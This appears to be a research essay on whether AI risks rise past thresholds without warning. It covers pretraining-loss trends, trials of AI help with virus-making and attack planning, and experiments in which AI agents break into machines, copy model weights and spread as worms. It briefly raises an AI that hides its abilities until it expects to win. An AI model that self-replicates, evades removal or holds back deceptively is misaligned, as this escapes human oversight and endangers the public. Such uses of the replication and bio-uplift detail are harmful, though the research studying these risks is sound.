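AI developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

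*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year after.

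The acceleration may have an ordinary cause: a backlog of research reaching models all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving together. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks others should have to explain the acceleration better before being preferred. A backlog can still produce a real jump in what models can do, but it would not suggest that the faster pace will last.

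Loss is a poor guide to when any particular ability will appear, because it averages over everything the model predicts. Suppose a skill matters for one prediction in 10,000, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 90%. The model has almost fully gained the skill, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, about 1/350 of the recent yearly fall. Loss could also fall a long way through small improvements everywhere, without the model gaining any dangerous skill.

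Loss and abilities are still connected. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit, which counts against the idea that scoring explains every jump. If dangerous abilities also have such thresholds, models will reach them sooner when loss falls faster, but the loss curve does not show where the thresholds are.

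Much of what makes a model good at exploits also comes after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems by being rewarded for success. Broader measures of ability have not sped up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two general indices of ability did not.

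Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models, lists as one of its limitations that models may change suddenly as they are scaled up.

### Gains without a new model

People can also get much better results from an existing model without changing it. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on a standard test from 17.7% to 78.7%. Anyone who had tested the model without those words would have badly underestimated its ability.

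Today's models reason at length without such a prompt, but more reasoning can still improve their performance. OpenAI reports that all three GPT-5.6 models improved markedly on cybersecurity tasks when allowed to reason more. Extra training on an existing model helps too. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives ExploitGym scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.5.

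The 39.5% score is higher than the 32.1% that OpenAI later reported for the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either the newer model was worse at this or, more likely, the test conditions had changed. In another published test, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 ExploitGym problems (13%), about half the score Neowin gives. If differences in set-up can double a score, they can affect it more than the step from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber.

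Tools and extra attempts may also explain part of the recent speed-up in AI progress generally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers introduced models that reason before answering. Only an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, did not show this speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits.

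What an attacker can do with a model also depends on the model's tools, instructions and budget. This ability can increase suddenly, months after the developer finished testing, when somebody publishes a better program for running the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot then withdraw the model.

### Does the threshold argument need sudden abilities?

The threshold argument does not require sudden jumps in ability, because smooth improvement can be enough when every step must succeed or when a reproduction number passes one. Showing that a jump disappears under a score that gives partial credit therefore does not refute the argument. To refute it, a critic would have to show that partial success causes some harm, or that ability improves slowly enough for people to notice failed attempts.

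A sudden gain in ability would make the danger rise faster, but only if it came at a step where attackers often fail. In the earlier example of nineteen easy steps and one hard one, a new model that raised success on the hard step from 5% to 80% would raise the chance of completing the task from 4% to 66% in a single release. If the model instead improved greatly at something attackers already do well, the danger would hardly change.

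A leap in ability may not lead to a leap in harm either. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders first, and the run that found 948 flaws in Linux also produced a patch for each. Defenders cannot send out a patch overnight against a biological weapon, but an attacker has to do physical work that no software benchmark measures.

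## Does AI help with biological weapons switch on at a threshold?

Laboratory trials can measure the physical work that software benchmarks miss. In the largest trial so far, beginners attempted the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus, and overall those with AI did no better than those without it. But they used models from mid-2025, and a later study of their notebooks and chats suggests that many of them failed partly because of AI mistakes that newer models no longer make.

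### Why researchers expect a threshold

Making a biological weapon takes many stages. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* lists choosing an agent, producing it, scaling up production, stabilising it, testing it and spreading it. Each stage takes different skills, and even the American and Soviet state programmes had agents that failed partway through. Because every stage must succeed, the overall chance of success is roughly p^n, where p is the chance of success at each stage and n is the number of stages.

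Attempts are also rare, so there may be few failures to learn from, and a single success with a contagious agent could cause a catastrophe.

The argument for a threshold is strongest for contagious viruses. A trial of virus-making skills is also most informative about these weapons. The argument is weaker for agents that rarely pass from person to person, such as anthrax. The harm from these agents depends on how much an attacker makes and how well the attacker spreads it, so a poor attempt might injure a few people and serve as a precursor incident.

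### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial to find out, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

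The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

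Staff gave participants goals but no instructions. Each person had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The virus they were trying to produce was harmless. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
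| Cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

Cell culture showed the largest gap between the AI and internet groups. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so one such result among five tasks is not very surprising. The gap was clearer among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average.

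Participants with AI also generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step except the last step of cloning. The all-or-nothing result for the core sequence doesn't show this partial progress.

### What the result rules out

The trial was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

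The trial had so little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also combines all five tasks in one statistical model, which is more sensitive. In that model, AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Active Site chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The paper reasonably concludes that mid-2025 models probably had no large effect.

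The results also show how much success depends on the person. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier point that successes cluster, because a careful person tends to be careful at everything. An attacker is one person or a few, and the average beginner's success rate may be a poor guide to theirs.

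The trial also left out much of what an attacker would need to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. On the other hand, participants had only 156 hours, could not study between sessions and presumably cared less about succeeding than a determined attacker would.

### How much of the failure came from bad advice

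In the original analysis, the AI group seemed to know what to do in the cloning task but lack the practical skill to do it. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 ended up with the correct DNA.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and collaborated with researchers at RAND, a policy research institute. They found that many people coded as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method to join them, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

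Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the success rate for the practical part would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%. Choosing the pieces was computer work that the AI models should have been good at, but they often got it wrong, and beginners had no way to notice.

The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. People who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, and some who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. It can still serve as an upper estimate of what better advice would have achieved. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. One in three of the successful cloners in the AI group also completed the rest of the core sequence. At that rate, about eight of the 77 would have completed it instead of four.

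A second trial of the same size could easily miss that improvement. The RNA task produced exactly these numbers, eight successes with AI and five without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that mid-2025 models did much worse on badly written questions. This weakness matters a lot for beginners, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include. Nobody has yet shown that the newer models raise success in the laboratory, but one reason for the 2025 result no longer applies.

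### From no effect to a large one

Small reductions in error can make an effect that a trial would miss easy to detect. Suppose the core sequence has 20 equally difficult steps. A 6.6% success rate for the whole sequence means that each step works about 87% of the time. Now suppose AI prevents some share of the errors.

| Errors AI prevents at each step | Success over 20 steps | Would a trial of this size detect it? |
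|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | There is nothing to detect |
| A quarter | 13% | Probably not |
| Half | 27% | Very probably |
| Three quarters | 52% | Almost certainly |

A model that prevented a quarter of errors would double the success rate, but the researchers would probably report no significant effect. If the next model prevented a third of the remaining errors, success would double again, to 27%, and this time the researchers would report a significant effect. The first model would already have increased the danger, but someone who read only the two headlines would think the danger had switched on between the models.

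Real participants differ in skill, so the success rate of a whole group would rise more gradually than this. AI also may not help with every step, which is a larger complication. If it gives perfect advice on ten of the steps but no help with the other ten, which depend on manual technique, the success rate rises to 26% and stays there, however good the model becomes. With 40 manual steps instead of ten, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.4%, even with perfect advice on the other steps.

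A null result in 2025 could therefore be followed by a large effect in 2026, or people's lack of manual skill could continue to limit how much AI helps. Which is more likely depends on how many steps require manual skill, how quickly people acquire it, and whether machines can replace it. OpenAI has begun to look at the last of these. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow by itself, using harmless organisms. If a model could direct laboratory robots through a whole procedure, an attacker's lack of manual skill would matter much less.

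### Trials of planning

Most other trials have tested plans or written answers. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they cover only the steps where AI is most likely to help.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. Teams using one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams using another did slightly better. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to answer, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their underlying ability.

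OpenAI published a similar study that year, of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The study used a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither result was statistically significant. If the difference is real, people with more training gain more from AI, perhaps because they can spot its mistakes.

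In 2025, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant risk. But this ratio depends heavily on how well people do without help. The internet group scored 25%, so if 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have improved results more than fourfold.

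Anthropic then ran two more trials in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card lists one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Another 2026 trial gave beginners difficult biology questions on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, but often did worse than the AI alone.

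The planning trials showed no clear effect in 2024 and large effects in 2026. The tasks, the scoring and the participants' training all changed between trials, so the results don't measure a trend. But they suggest that AI is already removing errors from the parts of the work that people do on paper. Removing those errors will matter much more once people start to succeed at the practical steps.

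Trained biologists could reach that point first, since they already make fewer practical errors. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps them. There are far fewer of them than beginners, and presumably very few want to cause an epidemic, but results for undergraduates don't show how much AI could help trained biologists.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by doing, which is hard to pass on in writing. Sceptics think the need for it will prevent most people from making biological weapons, even if AI gives them excellent instructions.

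Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce it until some of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site still took three more years of experiments. Production took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

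On this view, knowledge exists in teams and organisations as well as in individuals, so no one person has all of it. It is especially hard to build up in secret programmes, because hiding the work gets in the way of learning. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that new technologies would make biological weapons easy for amateurs. Each time, they overlooked the later stages of making a weapon and the difficulty of fitting the stages together.

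Peppin and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), they reviewed the research and found it immature, often speculative and not very transparent. The evidence available then suggested that AI models posed no immediate biological risk, and they called for better studies. The Active Site trial was the kind of test that had been missing. Its main result supported the sceptics, but the two later findings, about wrong advice and newer models, weakened that support.

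SecureBio replies to the sceptics that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years by their estimate, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years.

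Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. They also say that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. If so, each step is more likely to succeed than it looks.

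The Active Site results support each side on a different task. More than half of the beginners without AI managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But most participants failed at cloning even when they had the right materials and method, and fewer than one in five in either group produced the virus. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests being shown a technique helped more than reading about it.

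The disagreement is partly about what counts as the weapon. The Stepnogorsk factory had to make a large quantity of a stable product to a military standard. An attacker with a contagious agent might not need much of it, so several of the stages the Soviet scientists struggled with could be shorter or unnecessary. But few people have the skill to find or design such an agent, and the Active Site tasks did not test that skill.

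The two sides also imply that the danger would rise differently. If tacit knowledge adds more steps, and AI can gradually reduce errors in all of them, the threshold comes later, but the danger then rises just as steeply. If some steps depend on skills that AI cannot teach, the chance of success levels off below some limit. Months of practice would raise that limit, giving anyone watching a would-be attacker's purchases and failed experiments time to notice.

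### What forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people or does more than $1 trillion of damage. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%.

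In another scenario, AI helped 10% of non-experts make influenza virus and also helped with planning and obtaining materials. The median estimates rose to 2.3% among experts and 3% among superforecasters.

The first condition was a test score, and o3's results suggest that AI had probably met it by the time of the survey. If the experts had applied their own conditional estimate, their forecast should have been about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasters are not so sure a test score indicates that much risk.

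Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Professional and hobby forecasters came closer, with medians of 8% and 16%.

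Forecasters who answered again after learning the results lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate covers accidents as well as attacks. They expected slow progress in the laboratory, with 7% of a group using AI completing the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many people had worked from bad advice.

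Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk of an outbreak would change if more beginners succeeded in a future trial. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These estimates rise in nearly a straight line, with no threshold. But the forecasters linked the risk to laboratory success, not to AI ability. If laboratory success jumped from 5% to 50% over two or three model releases, their estimates imply that the risk would quadruple just as quickly.

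### How developers rate current models

AI companies already treat their best models as somewhat dangerous in biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the next level, CB-2, because the model cannot replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons.

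Anthropic holds the second judgement "with some uncertainty". When it released Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it described the same judgement as much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So a model can be judged to fall below the upper threshold and still add to the danger from skilled groups.

The evidence behind these ratings is thin in places. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that much of the CB-2 judgement depends on experts finding fault with the model's advice, and that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one who was unusually good or bad at getting help from the model could change the result.

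The lower rating does not necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial. Anthropic rated a model about a year newer than most of those in the trial, and "meaningfully help" could mean a modest increase in success, which the trial could not rule out even for the older models. Anthropic has not published a laboratory trial showing that beginners succeed more often with Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms. Claude Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the models it released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

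OpenAI began applying the safeguards for its High level of biological risk in July 2025, as a precaution. It also applied them when it released GPT-5 the following month, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The company still runs biology filters on its latest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' average of 22%. o3 scored 44% in spring 2025, so the best score has risen by about 17 points in a year and a half. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests.

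Steady scores on written questions suggest that no single recent release has transformed the advice models give. What people can do with a model could still rise steeply, because small improvements at each of many steps can multiply into a large improvement in the chance of completing them all.

The most abrupt change SecureBio found was in the safeguards. One test checks whether a model will help someone get dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, earlier models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2%. OpenAI fixed this before release, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The model's ability on this test was 70%, slightly below its predecessor's 73%. If the filters had also failed, attackers could suddenly have got much more help from a model that was no more capable at this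 task.

The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model has removed. This fits the evidence from the cloning task. A developer who tracked the choice of DNA pieces separately would have seen models become reliable at it, even if the success rate for the whole task had hardly moved.

### What the absence of attacks shows

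No known mass-casualty attack has used a biological weapon that AI helped to make. This offers little reassurance, because people seem to attempt such attacks very rarely. The best-known group to try, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, failed in the 1990s.

Suppose there is one serious attempt at a biological attack worldwide every five years on average (an invented figure). If AI had raised an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 30%, the chance of two years without a successful attack would fall only from 99.6% to 89%. Someone who initially thought the two success rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 47% chance after two years without a successful attack.

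Even ten years without a major human-caused epidemic would be only weak evidence that AI had not raised the risk. Experts put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and the risk with more capable AI at 1.5%, five times as high. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

The lack of attacks is better evidence against more extreme claims. If hundreds of people were attempting biological attacks each year and AI gave each of them a 30% chance of success, we would have seen some succeed by now. So either few people are trying or success is still unlikely, but we can't tell which from the number of attacks.

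Evidence of attempts would be more useful. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Their conversations gave the company some idea of how far the work had got and a chance to act before anyone was harmed. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves the developer no such record.

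## Would a self-sustaining AI system give warning first?

An AI system that copied itself to new computers and kept itself running might have nobody in charge of it, so the police might have no person to look for, as they would if someone misused an open-weight model. Such a system might cause serious harm without smaller incidents first, for two unrelated reasons. First, its copies might keep dying out until AI became slightly better at spreading, and then multiply. Second, a system might already be able to do harm but hold back until it expected to win. Researchers have run many experiments on copying, but most of the evidence on holding back is indirect.

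### What a copy needs to survive

To sustain itself, an AI system needs a copy of its model, computers to run it on, money to rent those computers (or a way to take them over), and a way to stay online once people start removing it. The reproduction number, R, depends on all of these, and copies keep multiplying only if R is above 1.

AISI tests these abilities with RepliBench, a benchmark of 20 kinds of task that it published in 2025. The tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and a model's parameters, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. RepliBench scores each task separately and does not test the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed on 15 of the 20 kinds of task by a fairly generous standard, a better than 50% chance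 of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A system that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would meet that standard. If it had one attempt at each of four such stages, it would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each stage, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. So the score is weak evidence about replication unless one knows how many times a system can fail and still continue.

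AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new computers and stay there. The tasks are simplified, and AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

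### Whole chains of copies

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the steps together in 2026. An AI agent had to break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy running. The researchers told the agent to do this and gave each target computer one simple weakness. The closed models could not copy their own parameters, so they installed an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows how far three versions of Claude got, excluding runs in which the model refused.

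| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the model to the target | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the model there | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| The copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

The number of working copies rose slightly, then by a very large amount three months later. The middle stages gave more warning, because by November 2025 the model could do nearly everything except get the copy to respond.

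If nothing else limited the copies, a fivefold rise in their success rate would multiply R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, by five, for example from 0.3 to 1.5. R would then skip the range just below 1, where chains of copies die out but grow long enough to attract attention.

Open-weight models could copy themselves too. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration it spread from a rented computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. But the researchers had put a weakness in each computer, and the agent never had to work out which computer to attack next.

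*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through a whole network. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released a worm that ran on an open-weight model into an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, and let it run for a week. On average, the worm spread to 20.4 machines, and the longest line of copies was about five generations. If each generation had been R times the size of the one before, R would have been about 1.5.

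So AI systems have already exceeded an R of 1, but in a network full of vulnerable machines. R depends on the surroundings as well as on the thing that spreads. Measles, for example, spreads quickly in an unvaccinated school and hardly at all in a vaccinated one.

### Copies on cheap devices

Most of these experiments needed computers with expensive AI chips, which are fairly rare and usually have an owner who looks after them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether household devices would be enough. They published their results in October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

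They first showed that a model could run on such hardware. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of a word, so the boxes would take about an hour to write 1,000 words.

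They tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. A worm on one of them had to find the other machines, copy itself over and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That projection uses a general index of AI ability, so a small model could match GLM-5.2's score without being as good at spreading.

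Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The target machines required no password, the researchers' software started the AI programs, and the programs were instructed to spread. These are fair objections to treating four out of five as a forecast. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

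Criminals already take over large numbers of badly protected devices, so the missing password matters less than it might seem. The test is evidence that a model can handle much of the work that follows a break-in. In a separate test, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, whereas whoever writes an ordinary worm has to prepare for each type in advance.

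The table sets out which of the requirements anyone has shown a system to meet outside a simplified test.

| Requirement | Best result so far | How realistic it was |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | Agents copied whole open-weight models to new machines | Real copying, between machines the researchers controlled |
| Access to more computers | Agents broke into a chain of three machines, and into most of a 33-machine network | The researchers had planted the weaknesses |
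| Cheap computing power | A model ran on 15 TV boxes | Real devices, which the researchers bought and connected |
| Money | Good scores on RepliBench's tasks | Simplified tests only |
| Staying online | A worm spread for a week | Isolated test network only |

No published experiment combines all five requirements. A system has to meet all of them, except that it doesn't need money if it steals its computing power.

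### Removal, running costs and competition

Whether copies multiply depends as much on how fast people remove them as on the AI's ability. Air and colleagues found that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect a break-in. A copy that made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts in that time and, at a 33% success rate against suitable machines, produce about 80 new copies.

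But most machines don't have both a powerful chip and a weakness the model could use. If one attempt in 80 reached a machine that did, R would be about 1. One in 160 would make it 0.5, and one in 40 would make it 2. Air and colleagues did not test finding such machines, which they think is probably the main obstacle in the real world. So nobody knows whether R on the open internet is close to 1 or a hundred times lower. The calculation also assumes that defenders would take as long to notice AI copies as they take to notice ordinary intruders.

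TV boxes are easier to find but much slower. Huxiu reports that setting up one new copy takes between 71 and 150 hours. Nolan reports that small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation, and up to 84% in later ones when earlier copies left them notes. If each attempt takes 100 hours, a copy would produce a successor about every nine days at the 45% rate and about every five days at the 84% rate. To keep R below 1, people would have to remove the average copy within that time.

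The notes' effect is worrying because it did not require a better model. If R rose in proportion to success at set-up, a population whose R started at 0.6 could reach 1.1 just by passing on what it had learned. Most chains would still die out in the first few generations. By chance, one might survive long enough to pass the threshold, and the earlier failures would have made the danger look smaller than it was.

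Crossing the threshold would not immediately cause a catastrophe, though. A worm that had only just crossed it would probably stop spreading after infecting a minority of the vulnerable machines, because it finds fewer new ones as it infects more. In the standard epidemic model, which assumes that every machine is equally exposed and nobody intervenes, the share of vulnerable machines eventually infected starts from zero at the threshold and rises quickly, to 18% at an R of 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

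Ordinary worms have passed this threshold many times. In 2017, WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days, and NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage. Both used a flaw whose fix had been available for months, and installing the fix stopped them. An AI worm could switch to another flaw. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training ended. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, highlights their finding that single break-in attempts often fail, but a population of copies keeps trying.

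How much harm the copies could do also depends on their combined computing power. Huxiu estimates that two million such devices have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a company could rent 40 of them for $100 to $160 an hour, or around a million dollars a year. The hijacked devices could still flood websites with traffic, as ordinary botnets do, but for work that requires thinking, they would be about as powerful as a small company's cloud account.

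Memory is another limit. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer that was already running some lights. The model passed six of eight checks, but tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. The version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the computer had free. Linking many devices avoids this limit but is slower.

A system that paid for its own computing would face competition instead. Renting one chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. A copy that earns slightly less than this shuts down, and one that earns twice as much can pay for a second copy. This threshold is sharp too. But anyone can rent the same chip and download the same model, so the price of any legal work it does should fall towards the cost of running it. Customers can also pay a little more for a stronger model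 from a large company. A rogue copy would need some advantage over these competitors, most obviously a willingness to commit crimes.

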